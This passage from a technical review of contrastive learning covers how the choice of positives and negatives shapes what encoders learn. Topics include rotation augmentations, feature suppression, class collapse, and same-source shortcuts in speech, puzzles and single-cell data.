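| MoCo with the same rotation for both versions | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| Separate spaces with rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Adding rotation made the angle much harder to recover and did not improve object recognition. Rotating both versions of a photo by the same angle barely restored the lost information, even though most negatives then had a different angle from the positive. This is probably because the photo's content is already enough to identify the positive, so matching the angle as well hardly lowers the loss.

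The last row shows leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC), the remedy of Xiao and colleagues. LooC adds several small networks on top of a shared encoder, each with its own output space and contrastive loss. One space is trained to be invariant to every augmentation, and each of the others is trained to be sensitive to one augmentation and invariant to the rest.

In the space for rotation, the positive is a version of the anchor's photo with the same angle but different colours. The negatives include other photos, as usual, and versions of the same photo at other angles. Recognising the photo isn't enough to tell the positive from those versions, so the encoder has to represent the angle. The shared encoder has to retain enough information for all the spaces, and a later task can use whichever parts it needs.

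LooC helped most with fine distinctions. On iNaturalist, a collection of photos of 1,010 species, accuracy rose from 36.2% with MoCo to 44.0% with LooC using colour and rotation, and to 46.1% when the classifier received the features from all the separate spaces. On 200 bird species, the same two versions of LooC raised accuracy from 36.7% to 39.6% and 39.3%, respectively.

LooC didn't remove every conflict between augmentations, so someone still has to choose which ones to use. Adding rotation raised accuracy from 29.2% to 34.2% on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints, but lowered it from 48.2% to 42.7% on photos with noise, blur and other damage. Adding random texture changes instead of rotation raised accuracy on the damaged photos to 51.3%.

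Another remedy is to add a second loss for predicting which augmentation produced a version. Xiao and colleagues describe earlier methods that trained networks only on such tasks, for example predicting how far a photo had been rotated. When combined with a contrastive loss, the prediction loss penalizes the encoder for discarding information about the augmentation. If a photo is equally likely to be at any of four angles, the average prediction loss cannot fall below log 4, or about 1.39, when the encoder ignores the angle, but it can fall close to zero when the encoder represents it.

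The two losses conflict if they apply to the same output, so the contrastive loss needs a separate output that can discard the angle. The right prediction task also depends on the transformation. A single photo often shows which way is up, but a photo of a blue car doesn't show whether the car was red before the colours were changed. To learn about colour changes, the network would need to compare two versions of the photo and predict the difference between them.

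### Recovering every factor

Under the content-style theorem, losing style counts as a success. Zaliaduonis and colleagues object that the theorem doesn't establish which factors are a nuisance, and that a later task may need factors the encoder has lost. They argue that contrastive learning is better understood as recovering all the factors that generated the data, along with the distances between samples.

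In their model, each sample comes from a point $z$ on a sphere, whose coordinates are the underlying factors. An encoder succeeds if its representation is the same point, up to a rotation or reflection of the whole sphere. For this to work, the positives must satisfy what they call the diversity condition. For almost every anchor $z$ and every region $A$ of the sphere,

$$P(\tilde z\in A\mid z)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(z'\in A)=0$$

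where $\tilde z$ is the positive's point and $z'$ that of a random sample. In other words, if samples occur in a region, a positive must have some chance of coming from there, whatever the anchor. A rule that always keeps one factor fixed breaks the condition, because positives can never have a different value of that factor.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient for recovery. The proof also assumes that samples are spread evenly over the sphere and that nearby points are more likely to be positives, with $\tilde z$ drawn as the positive for $z$ with density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,z\cdot\tilde z)$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The density-ratio result then gives an optimal score of $\kappa\,z\cdot\tilde z$ plus a constant. The encoder's score is cosine similarity divided by $\tau$, so if $\kappa=1/\tau$, the optimal encoder must reproduce the similarity of every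 pair of points, and therefore every distance.

To see what goes wrong when a factor is fixed, split $z$ into a part $u$ that positives share and a part $v$ that varies. An encoder can distort the sphere by multiplying $v$ by a number $\lambda$ slightly below 1 and scaling the result back to length 1. The similarity of a positive pair becomes

$$\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lambda^2\,v\cdot\tilde v}{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lambda^2\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

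Suppose both squared lengths are 0.5 and $v\cdot\tilde v$ is 0.3. Without distortion, the similarity is 0.80. Shrinking the varying part by 10% raises it to 0.82, since the two points now differ less. The distortion also makes the representations less evenly spread, which raises the spread term of the loss. But that term is flat at $\lambda=1$, so a small enough distortion raises it by less than the gain in similarity lowers the loss. Some distorted encoder therefore has a lower loss than every encoder that preserves the distances.

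Their experiments with three coordinates, described in the previous section, fit this prediction. Fixing one coordinate greatly reduced the variation a plain network explained. With ten coordinates, fixing just one caused nearly complete failure. For data made with a linear transformation, the explained variation fell from 97% to 2%. Fixing more coordinates did not steadily worsen the results, and with nine fixed, the explained variation was 30%.

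These results are consistent with the content-style theorem. Both accounts predict that the encoder will give less weight to factors that vary when others stay fixed, but they define success differently. Von Kügelgen and colleagues require the encoder only to keep the content, up to an invertible function, whereas Zaliaduonis and colleagues require it to keep every factor and preserve the distances as well.

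In the experiments with three coordinates, a linear copy of the fixed coordinate alone would have explained a third of the total variation. Three of the five transformations gave scores of only 5% to 13%, so the encoder hadn't kept even that coordinate in linear form. The content-style theorem allows this, because an invertible function can bend and stretch the content.

In practice, the disagreement is about how to choose augmentations. If the task is known, it makes sense to keep the attributes it needs and vary the rest. If the encoder has to serve unknown tasks, fixing any factor risks distorting the others, which favours varying everything, with small changes more common than large ones. Random rotation illustrates why small changes should be more common. It covers every available angle, but the anchor's angle gives no information about the positive's, and MoCo became worse at recovering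 the angle.

Ordinary accuracy tests can't settle the matter. On CIFAR-10, Zaliaduonis and colleagues got the best results with all three network types when they used every augmentation. They present this as support for more varied positives, but the invariance account also predicts it, because these augmentations change almost everything except the class.

### Positives that are different items

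Augmentations can only make changes that someone has programmed. Desai and colleagues point out that random changes to a photo don't show its subject from another angle or in another pose, or replace it with another member of the same class. Pairing different photos can supply this variation if there is some way to find photos that belong together.

One option is to let the encoder find the positives. NNCLR, or nearest-neighbour contrastive learning, makes two augmented versions of a photo, finds the representation of another photo closest to the first version, and uses it as the positive for the second. Mean Shift (MSF) uses several neighbours for more variety, but has to compute the loss for each one. All4One reduces this computation by combining the neighbours into a single summary.

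These methods need no labels, but they depend on what the encoder has already learned. If the encoder groups photos by background, it may pair a bird on a lake with a boat on a lake, and training on that pair would strengthen its reliance on background. A generative model can create a new image that resembles the anchor in a different setting, which avoids the search for neighbours but makes the result depend on the quality of the generated images.

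Where labels exist, supervised contrastive learning (SupCon) uses every other sample of the anchor's class in the batch as a positive. If $P$ is the set of these positives and $A$ contains all samples in the batch except the anchor, the loss for one anchor is

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{\exp(s_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A}\exp(s_a/\tau)}$$

where $s_p$ and $s_a$ are similarities to the anchor. This is InfoNCE averaged over several positives. Samples of the same class no longer count as negatives, but they still share the total probability, so with five positives the best possible share for each is one fifth.

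The labels now determine what the encoder is trained to ignore. If the label is "dog", training encourages the encoder to discard breed, pose and background. In the extreme case, it maps all dog photos to one point, which the next section discusses. If the same photos were labeled by breed, training would encourage the encoder to keep the breed.

Gains from these methods are hard to attribute because many of the methods mix same-class pairs with ordinary augmented pairs or with neighbours from the wrong class. To isolate the effect of same-class pairs, Alkhalefi and colleagues matched photos by hand in 187 ImageNet classes, pairing two examples of the same kind of object in different settings. This took six months of full-time work and produced 157 pairs per class, or 29,359 in total. The comparison set had the same classes and number of pairs, but each pair was two augmented versions of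 one photo. Both sets used the same augmentations.

After 200 passes through the data, SimCLR trained on the matched photos scored 85.59% on STL-10, compared with 81.76% for the augmented pairs. After 800 passes, the gap was similar, at 86.56% and 82.41%. VICReg, which uses no negative pairs, improved less, from 85.5% to 87.0%.

The difference was much larger when cropping was the only augmentation. SimCLR then reached 64.23% with the matched photos and 24.25% with the augmented pairs. Two photos of different trucks usually differ in colour, lighting and background, so the encoder can't rely on those to find the positive. The matched pairs therefore partly replaced colour distortion, although 64.23% is still far below the 85.59% with all augmentations.

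The comparison has a confounder, because a pair of different photos contains two source images and an augmented pair contains only one. Alkhalefi and colleagues call for stronger controls on this. Their tests with smaller datasets allow a rough check. SimCLR scored 81.68% with 50 matched pairs per class, which contain at most 100 source photos per class, and 78.97% with augmented pairs from 100 photos per class. The extra photos may thus explain part of the original gain, but an advantage of about 2.7 percentage points remains.

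People chose the matched pairs using class labels, which ordinary contrastive learning doesn't have, and Alkhalefi and colleagues favoured classes that overlap with those in the test sets. The result shows that good same-class pairs help with recognising those classes, but an automatic method would have to find such pairs reliably.

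## When a pair shares several features, which ones does the model learn?

A positive pair usually shares several features. Two photos of the same dog may both show its breed, its collar and the lawn behind it, and any of these could help the encoder identify the positive. The content-style theorem predicts that an ideal encoder keeps everything the pair shares, but trained encoders often keep only some of it, a problem called feature suppression.

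An encoder can reach a low loss without learning every feature a pair shares. In the content-and-source example, an encoder that already recognised the source barely lowered its loss by learning content as well. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) shows the same with CIFAR-10 photos. Each photo had its own watermark in one corner, and both augmented versions kept it. SimCLR's loss quickly dropped to zero, because matching watermarks was enough to find the positive. Without the watermarks, the loss fell much more slowly.

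How much information has to be missing before a feature counts as suppressed depends on the definition. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, use a strict one. An encoder suppresses a feature if its representations have the same distribution whatever the feature's value, so that nobody could recover the feature from them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, only require that no weighted sum of the representation's numbers reproduces the feature exactly:

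$$\min_a\; E\Big[\big(h(x)-a^\top(g(x)-E\,g(x))\big)^2\Big] > 0$$

Here $h(x)$ is the feature's value minus its average, $g$ is the encoder and $a$ holds the weights. By this definition, almost every real encoder suppresses some feature. Most experiments instead compare linear probe accuracy with and without a competing feature.

### Digits and random bits

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets in which they could control the competing features. For one dataset, they laid nine copies of a handwritten MNIST digit over each ImageNet photo before augmenting it, and varied how many different digit images they used. When many photos share the same digit image, it doesn't help much in finding the positive, but it becomes more useful as the number of digit images grows.

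With more digit images, SimCLR's representations became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising ImageNet classes. Changing the batch size made almost no difference. The digits had little effect on a network trained with ImageNet labels, so the photos must still have been recognisable.

Another experiment used images of two digits on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table shows how accurately a linear probe recognised the 20-pixel digit.

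| Width of the other digit | Trained on labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

An untrained network scored about 17%, so SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit at a temperature of 0.2. It still recognised the larger digit at least 97% of the time in every case. Random cropping can't be the main cause, since the small digit was easy to learn next to one of its own size. Having many objects in the image isn't enough to cause suppression either, because accuracy was still about 99% with eight digits of equal size.

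The third dataset had a shortcut with no visual content. Chen, Luo and Li drew a random integer for each image, wrote it in binary and added each bit as an extra channel with the same value at every pixel. The augmentations changed only the ordinary colour channels, so both versions of an image had identical bits. A few bits sharply lowered accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the colour channels completely. Larger batches, other contrastive losses and MoCo's queue didn't prevent this.

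So few bits are enough because two photos in a batch rarely share the same integer. Fifteen bits can represent 32,768 integers, so in a batch of 1,024 photos there is only about a 3% chance that any other photo has the anchor's integer. An encoder that uses only the bits will therefore almost always find the positive. Each extra bit doubles the batch size needed to make such coincidences equally common, so 30 bits would require a batch of about 34 million. The bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by compressing and reconstructing its input, probably because the bits don't help it reconstruct the rest of the image.

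### Several optimal encoders

Robinson and colleagues proved that suppression can occur even when training reaches the lowest possible loss. They assume that each sample has several independent features, and that each feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere with as many dimensions as the encoder's output. They also assume that positives share all the features and that the number of negatives is unlimited. Under these conditions, for any chosen feature, some optimal encoder suppresses it and another fully distinguishes its values.

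The proof uses an encoder that outputs only the value of one shared feature. It maps both members of each positive pair to the same point, so alignment is perfect. Its outputs cover the sphere evenly because the feature's values do, so uniformity is perfect too. Wang and Isola had already shown that this combination minimises the loss. Encoding any of the other shared features would also minimise it, so the loss doesn't determine which one the encoder learns.

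This result is compatible with the content-style theorem, which gives the representation one dimension for every shared factor. Here, a single feature fills the whole representation. The assumption of an even spread also excludes coarse features. An encoder that recognised only ten colours would produce only ten distinct points, which is far from uniform. The proof therefore shows that equally rich features can tie for the lowest loss, but it does not show that the model will learn simple features over richer ones.

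Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that each have one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to make fewer mistakes about colour but more about shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on STL-10 photos with digits laid over them, those with a lower loss tended to recognise digits better but objects worse.

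At high temperatures, the encoders represented colour well and shape and texture poorly, while at low temperatures this reversed. Choosing harder negatives had the same effect as lowering the temperature. Once an encoder relies on colour, the negatives closest to the anchor tend to have the anchor's colour, so the encoder needs shape or texture to tell them from the positive.

A second theorem explains why the encoder then learns colour less well. Under the same assumptions, every optimal encoder suppresses any feature that the anchor shares with the positive and all the negatives. Training that concentrates on negatives with the anchor's colour comes close to this situation.

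### Implicit feature modification

To avoid this trade-off, Robinson and colleagues developed implicit feature modification (IFM). It makes the contrastive task harder by changing the representations instead of the images:

1. Encode the anchor, the positive and the negatives as vectors of length 1, written $v$, $v^+$ and $v_i^-$.
2. Move each candidate's vector a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss most. Differentiating the loss shows that this direction is $-v$ for the positive and $v$ for every negative.
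3. Compute the loss again. Because $v$ has length 1, the positive's similarity to the anchor has fallen by $\varepsilon$ and each negative's has risen by $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon=-\log\frac{\exp((s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau)}{\exp((s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau)+\sum_i\exp((s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau)}$$

4. Train on the average of the ordinary loss and this one.

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $\exp(\varepsilon/\tau)$ shows that the new loss is InfoNCE with each negative counted $\exp(2\varepsilon/\tau)$ times. In the earlier dog example at temperature 0.1, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 counts each negative 7.4 times and reduces the positive's share from 0.73 to 0.27. So an encoder that already uses one feature to find the positive still has a substantial loss, which it can reduce by learning other features.

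Robinson and colleagues interpret the shift as removing whatever features the encoder currently uses. They found the real photos closest to the shifted representation of a car. After a small shift, these showed a different car with a similar colour and pose, and after a large one, a different type of vehicle. However, the formula adds the same amount to every negative's similarity, so it doesn't single out colour or any other feature.

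On Trifeature, IFM improved the representation of colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. The gains on natural images were smaller. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 80.4% with an improved version of MoCo and at most 81.1% with IFM. On lung scans, the share of variation explained in one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but accuracy in grading breathlessness barely changed.

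### Class collapse and simplicity bias

Supervised contrastive learning can lose features in a different way, because it rewards the encoder for ignoring differences within a class. This can lead to class collapse, where the encoder no longer distinguishes dog breeds, for example. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) analyses both class collapse and feature suppression with the same simplified model.

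Each sample in their model is a sum of perpendicular vectors for a class (dog or cat), a subclass (fluffy or not) and one of several irrelevant backgrounds, plus noise. Augmentation replaces only the noise. The encoder is linear, and the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training samples. The loss is a relative of InfoNCE that is easier to analyse:

$$-2\,E\big[g(x)\cdot g(x^+)\big]+E\big[(g(x)\cdot g(x^-))^2\big]$$

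With class labels, every optimal encoder gives all the training samples of a class the same representation. Xue and colleagues proved that some of these encoders can still separate fluffy dogs from other dogs almost perfectly on new data. Such an encoder represents fluffiness but uses the particular noise in each training sample to cancel it out. New samples have different noise, so the difference between the two subclasses reappears. The optimal encoder with the smallest weights doesn't represent fluffiness at all, so it merges the two subclasses on new data too.

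They also proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, learns the subclasses early on if the average value of the subclass feature is far enough from zero. They showed that it later unlearns them only in experiments, not by proof. When they trained a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels, a probe's accuracy on the 100 finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell. Accuracy on the broad classes didn't fall.

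Xue and colleagues conjecture that the cause is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions, such as those with small weights. Researchers still disagree about which solutions gradient descent favours in problems of this kind.

Two further theorems cover contrastive learning without labels, again for the optimal encoder with the smallest weights. If the representation has too few dimensions for all the features, this encoder keeps those that vary most across the dataset. If the class isn't among them, the encoder drops it, even though another optimal encoder keeps it. With enough dimensions, the encoder with the smallest weights keeps the class too.

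Extra dimensions don't help in the situation the other theorem describes, where almost every sample has its own background and augmentation slightly alters the class feature but leaves the background unchanged. The smallest-weight encoder then does not represent the class, however many dimensions it has. This is an extreme version of the cropping problem, in which a photo's colours survive augmentation better than the object does.

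Experiments with random bits are consistent with this account. On CIFAR-100 with one added bit, making the network 32 times as wide raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 11.67% to 38.51%. But a wider network also has more capacity in general, so reduced suppression may not explain the whole gain. On MNIST, larger representations helped when there were few bits but not when there were 15.

Combining the supervised and unsupervised losses still requires class labels, but it can prevent both failures, because the supervised loss rewards learning the class feature and the unsupervised loss rewards learning whatever distinguishes individual samples. Xue and colleagues proved this for certain feature strengths in their model. On CIFAR-100 without added bits, accuracy on the finer classes rose from 26.11% with supervised contrastive learning alone to 41.37% with the combined loss.

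### Rare features and common backgrounds

A feature can also be hard to learn because it's rare. If only a few photos show a particular kind of animal, recognising it helps a lot in matching those photos to their positives but hardly changes the average loss. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, using a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In their data model, each input combines a few features from a long list, plus noise, and some features are more common than others.

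They proved that the network represents rare features with smaller weights. It also has fewer neurons guaranteed to specialise in a single feature. If there are $d$ features and $m$ neurons, the guaranteed number for each feature is proportional to

$$m\,d^{-(\epsilon_{\max}/\epsilon_{\min})^2}$$

where $\epsilon_{\max}$ and $\epsilon_{\min}$ are the relative frequencies of the most common and rarest features. When all features are equally common, this is $m/d$. If the most common feature is twice as frequent as the rarest, it falls to $m/d^4$. These are lower bounds, so the real number of specialised neurons may fall much less.

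Their remedy, adapted from earlier work, is to switch off the neurons with the smallest weights while computing the representations, but still update them. Many of these neurons represent rare features, so samples with those features get a higher loss and have more influence on training. On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class had 100 times as many photos as its smallest, this raised linear probe accuracy from 47.12% to 54.93% and narrowed the accuracy gap between the most common and rarest fifths of the classes from 7.11 to 4.38 percentage points. On a similarly unbalanced CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 7 points but the gap hardly changed, so part of the benefit isn't specific to rare classes.

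Very common features cause a different problem. A blue sky may appear behind both birds and planes. The loss rewards the model for representing two versions of one bird photo similarly, sky included, but also for separating the bird from a plane in front of the same sky. Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026) argue in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* that these opposing pushes on the numbers representing the sky roughly cancel on average but vary a lot from batch to batch.

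One test of this used encoders whose outputs can't be negative, which makes each output number easier to interpret. On CIFAR-100, the numbers that were nonzero for more images also had more variable gradients, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.82 during training. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because the gradient of a number that is usually zero would vary little even without one.

Cui and colleagues added a small network that selects which numbers in the representation to switch off for each image, with a penalty for departing from a target level of sparsity. On 100 ImageNet classes, a score for how closely individual numbers correspond to single classes rose from 14.93 to 36.14, while linear probe accuracy rose only from 69.63% to 70.44%. The change made the representation easier to interpret, but little class information had been missing from it.

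### How much of this happens with natural data?

Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their datasets aren't fully realistic. Few natural photos contain a perfect identifier that every augmentation preserves. The colour shortcut in cropped photos shows that suppression also occurs in natural images, but standard augmentations already prevent much of it. This may be why methods designed to counter suppression achieve large gains on artificial data and small ones elsewhere.

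Wu and colleagues' results show this contrast. Their method maximises the variation between images relative to the variation between two versions of the same image. They first tested it on artificial data with two useful coordinates and 16 irrelevant ones, which the augmentation changed only slightly. In a single run, a nearest-neighbour classifier was right 85.3% of the time with their method and 58.0% with SimCLR, where guessing would give 50%. On photos of white blood cells, the two methods scored 99.42% and 98.45% at identifying cell types. In diagnosing a form of leukaemia, their method was right for 18 of 24 patients and SimCLR for 16, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

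Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, trained an audio encoder to match recordings with text. Adding a large amount of speech paired with its transcript raised the encoder's accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotions from 34.8% to 21.1%.

Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions mentioned emotions or sounds such as laughter didn't help. A caption like "a man yelling, ducks nearby" also describes the scene, so the encoder could match it by recognising the ducks. Tonmoy then replaced the 25,392 different captions with 16 that described only the emotional tone. Training on the same audio with these captions gave an average emotion accuracy of 31.0% over three runs, compared with 22.1% for the original captions, while keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%.

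Tonmoy concludes that an encoder learns an attribute only when it can't separate the negatives without it. But the new captions also changed the positives, because a recording and its caption no longer had the scene in common. Grouping clips with similar scenes into the same batch, which changed only the negatives, had no effect on emotion accuracy. This was a weak test, because it raised the average similarity of captions within a batch only from 0.65 to 0.71.

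The experiment used one audio model, and in its main emotion test, actors read set sentences. On a test with improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy only from 20.4% to 22.3%.

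## What goes wrong when positive pairs come from the same source?

An easy way to make a positive pair is to take two pieces of one recording, one video or one person's heartbeat. The two pieces share whatever stays constant in that source, such as a speaker's voice or the room behind an actor. Negatives from other sources rarely share these features, so an encoder can find the positive by recognising the source while learning little about what happens within it.

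Taking negatives from the same source removes this shortcut, as in the earlier content-and-source example. But anything else that stays constant within the source also stops helping to distinguish positives from negatives, so this fix works only for attributes that vary within the source.

### Speakers and speech sounds

In a speech recording, the voice stays the same while the speech sounds, or phones, change several times a second. Van den Oord and colleagues trained contrastive predictive coding on excerpts just over a second long, taken from 100 hours of speech by 251 people, and compared five ways of choosing negatives. The table shows how accurately a linear probe then identified phones.

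| Source of the negatives | Phone accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mixed speakers, including the current excerpt | 64.6% |
| Mixed speakers, excluding the current excerpt | 57.3% |
| Same speaker, including the current excerpt | 65.5% |
| Same speaker, excluding the current excerpt | 64.6% |
| Current excerpt only | 65.2% |

Restricting the negatives to one speaker raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points when the anchor's own excerpt was excluded from the negatives, but by only 0.9 when it was included. This is probably because the anchor's excerpt already supplies negatives with the right voice. Each processor drew its negatives from a batch of eight excerpts, so if it drew them evenly, about one in eight came from the anchor's excerpt. Recognising the voice narrowed the candidates to that eighth, and the encoder then had to tell them apart by their sounds. Without the anchor's excerpt, almost no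 negatives had the anchor's voice, so the voice alone was usually enough to find the positive.

The main shortcut was probably the speaker's voice, or the microphone and room that went with it. If it had been something specific to one excerpt, such as a passing noise, excluding the current excerpt should have hurt the same-speaker version badly too, but that version's score fell by only 0.9 points. A difference that small may be chance, since the comparison gives one figure per setting and no spread between runs. Using only the current excerpt did about as well as anything else, and it doesn't require knowing who is speaking.

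*Unsupervised Speech Segmentation and Variable Rate Representation Learning* (Bhati, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern on a different task, which is to locate the boundaries between phones and between words. The model places a phone boundary where the representations of neighbouring moments differ sharply. An encoder that mostly represented the voice would give neighbouring moments similar representations even across a boundary. The scores below are R-values averaged over three runs. A model scores 100 only if it finds every boundary to within 20 milliseconds and adds no false ones.

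| Boundaries | Speech collection | Negatives from mixed recordings | Negatives from the same recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | TIMIT | 86.3 | 86.73 |
| Phones | Buckeye | 71.96 | 80.23 |
| Words | TIMIT | 37.44 | 40.03 |
| Words | Buckeye | 41.21 | 44.49 |

Same-recording negatives did better in all four comparisons, although the gain for phones on TIMIT was tiny.

Encoders trained only with same-speaker negatives still capture information about the speaker. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, examined two contrastive predictive coding models trained this way. From the representation of a single 10-millisecond frame, a linear probe identified which of 40 people was speaking 99.6% of the time for the larger model and 89.8% for the smaller one.

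Same-speaker negatives remove the reward for matching voices, but they don't penalise the encoder for representing the voice. Representing it may be useful, since people pronounce the same vowel differently and information about the speaker could help identify the vowel. A third model, which predicts upcoming frames without negatives, also retained speaker information, with a probe accuracy of 84.5%.

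Liu and colleagues found speaker and phone information in nearly separate parts of the representation. They averaged the representations for each speaker and found the directions in which these averages varied most, then did the same for each phone. In the larger model, the similarity between each of the 20 main speaker directions and its closest phone direction averaged 0.13, which means they were nearly at right angles.

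The speaker can therefore be taken out after training. For each speaker direction $v$, a vector of length 1, they replaced a representation $z$ with

$$z' = z-(z\cdot v)\,v$$

which leaves nothing along $v$. In the larger model, this cut speaker accuracy from 99.6% to 17.7%, while phone accuracy only changed from 74.8% to 74.6%. It also became slightly easier to match the same sounds spoken by different people, with errors falling from 4.11% to 3.77%. The method needs speaker labels but no transcripts. It removed less when they learned the directions from one group of speakers and applied them to another, leaving speaker accuracy at 34.5%.

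### Mazes and the order of moves

The same shortcut can ruin a representation meant for planning. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) studies this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze. A program can solve such puzzles by choosing moves that bring the position closer to the goal, if it has a good measure of closeness. Ziarko and colleagues wanted to use the distance between two representations as that measure.

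The training data consists of trajectories, each a sequence of positions from one attempt at a puzzle. In the usual method, the anchor is a random position, the positive is a later position from the same trajectory (usually a nearby one), and the negatives come from other trajectories. Each Sokoban trajectory has its own randomly generated walls, so an encoder can identify the positive just by comparing walls.

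Accuracy on the contrastive task rose to almost 100% nearly immediately, but distances between representations corresponded poorly to the number of moves between positions. When Ziarko and colleagues plotted the representations in two dimensions, the positions from each maze formed a tight, isolated cluster. They saw the same pattern in Digit Jumper, a game played on a grid of numbers that stays fixed during each attempt.

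Their explanation splits each position into a context, which stays constant throughout the trajectory, and a part that changes. In Sokoban, the context is the walls and targets, and the changing part is where the player and boxes are. Let $X$ be the anchor, $X^+$ the positive and $C$ the context. The information that the anchor and context together provide about the positive can be divided up in two ways:

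$$I(X^+;X,C)=I(X^+;C)+I(X^+;X\mid C)=I(X^+;X)+I(X^+;C\mid X)$$

The anchor already shows the maze, so once it is known, the context adds nothing and the last term is zero. Rearranging gives

$$I(X^+;X\mid C)=I(X^+;X)-I(X^+;C)$$

If all the negatives share the anchor's context, lowering the contrastive loss raises a lower bound on the left-hand side of the equation. That side equals the information the anchor provides about the positive, minus the information the maze alone provides.

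As with speech, a trained encoder may still retain the context. The method also requires knowing what the context is, and a program can't determine from its first Sokoban board that boxes move and walls don't.

The practical method, CRTR, avoids this problem by sampling several positive pairs from each trajectory instead of one. It otherwise uses in-batch negatives as usual, so some of an anchor's negatives come from its own trajectory, often from further away in time than the positive.

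Even a few negatives from the same trajectory can matter. Suppose a batch contains 512 pairs, two from each trajectory. Each anchor then has 510 negatives from other trajectories and one from its own. An encoder that only recognises the maze can narrow the 512 candidates to two, which lowers the loss from log 512, or 6.24, to log 2, or 0.69. To lower the loss further, it has to learn about time. At that point, nearly all the gradient on the negatives falls on the one from the same maze.

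So CRTR still rewards the encoder for recognising the maze, but the encoder can no longer succeed by doing only that. In the plots, positions from different mazes were grouped by how close they were to being solved.

Sampling two pairs per trajectory improved results on every puzzle where Ziarko and colleagues tested it. Sampling more than two made results slightly worse on Sokoban and often much worse on other puzzles. Taking all negatives from the anchor's own trajectory also hurt performance, although this is closer to the method in the theory and the equivalent worked well for speech. This is possibly because training then never compares positions from different trajectories, so it doesn't determine how far apart they should be.

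The way the extra negatives are added to the batch also matters. Ziarko and colleagues tried giving each anchor one additional negative from its own trajectory, without making that position part of any positive pair, but this worked poorly. They suggest this is because anchors push such a position away and none pulls it closer. In CRTR, every negative is also some anchor's positive. Rescaling the extra negatives fixed the problem for lightly scrambled Rubik's Cubes, but not for heavily scrambled ones or for Sokoban.

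CRTR was tested on five puzzles: Sokoban, Digit Jumper, the Rubik's Cube, the 15-puzzle (sliding numbered tiles into order) and Lights Out (switching off a grid of lights that affect their neighbours). In the main test, a search program used the distances between representations to decide which positions to explore first. CRTR was among the best methods on all five and strictly the best on two. Its largest gains were on Sokoban and Digit Jumper, where the context never changes.

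The smaller gain on the Rubik's Cube is harder to explain, because a cube has no fixed context. But each move leaves much of the cube unchanged, and the unchanged stickers may act as a temporary context. On the more scrambled positions, one can tell with 90% accuracy whether two positions form a positive pair just by counting the stickers that differ. CRTR also made the representations of a simulated robot hand follow time order more closely. Their rank correlation with the true order was above 0.9, compared with between 0.5 and 0.8 for the usual method. Ziarko and colleagues found this surprising and could only guess that the hand's starting position plays a similar role.

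They also tested the representations without search, by always moving to the neighbouring position closest to the goal. With up to 6,000 moves allowed, this solved nearly every instance of four puzzles, including every Rubik's Cube. But the solutions were long. On the cube, they averaged 448.7 moves, compared with 1,830.3 for the usual contrastive method and about 100 for the methods beginners learn. Searching gave much shorter solutions, averaging about 57 moves, but solved only 63% of cubes within the same limit.

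Sokoban was the exception. CRTR solved few of its puzzles without search, probably because a wrong push can leave a box permanently stuck. The representations can capture progress towards the goal without capturing which moves are irreversible.

### Lists of genes

In the maze example, the encoder could ignore everything that changed. A similar problem arises with single-cell measurements, which record how active each gene is in a cell. These measurements contain many zeros, and models take only a limited number of genes as input, so different cells have different lists of genes. If both halves of a positive pair come from the same cell, the encoder may be able to identify the positive from the list alone, without using the activity values.

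Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on positive pairs from the same cell in *Beyond Gene Reconstruction*. Both halves of a pair listed all the cell's genes, but each included values for a different subset of them. To keep the model from matching halves by their gene lists alone, they added negatives with the same genes but shuffled values.

To test this, they continued training two copies of one saved model, one with four shuffled negatives per anchor and one without. After 1,000 updates, they measured the probability each copy assigned to the positive in a set with four negatives.

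| Training | Against other cells | Against shuffled values | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without shuffled negatives | 0.997 | 0.639 | 0.358 |
| With four shuffled negatives | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.028 |

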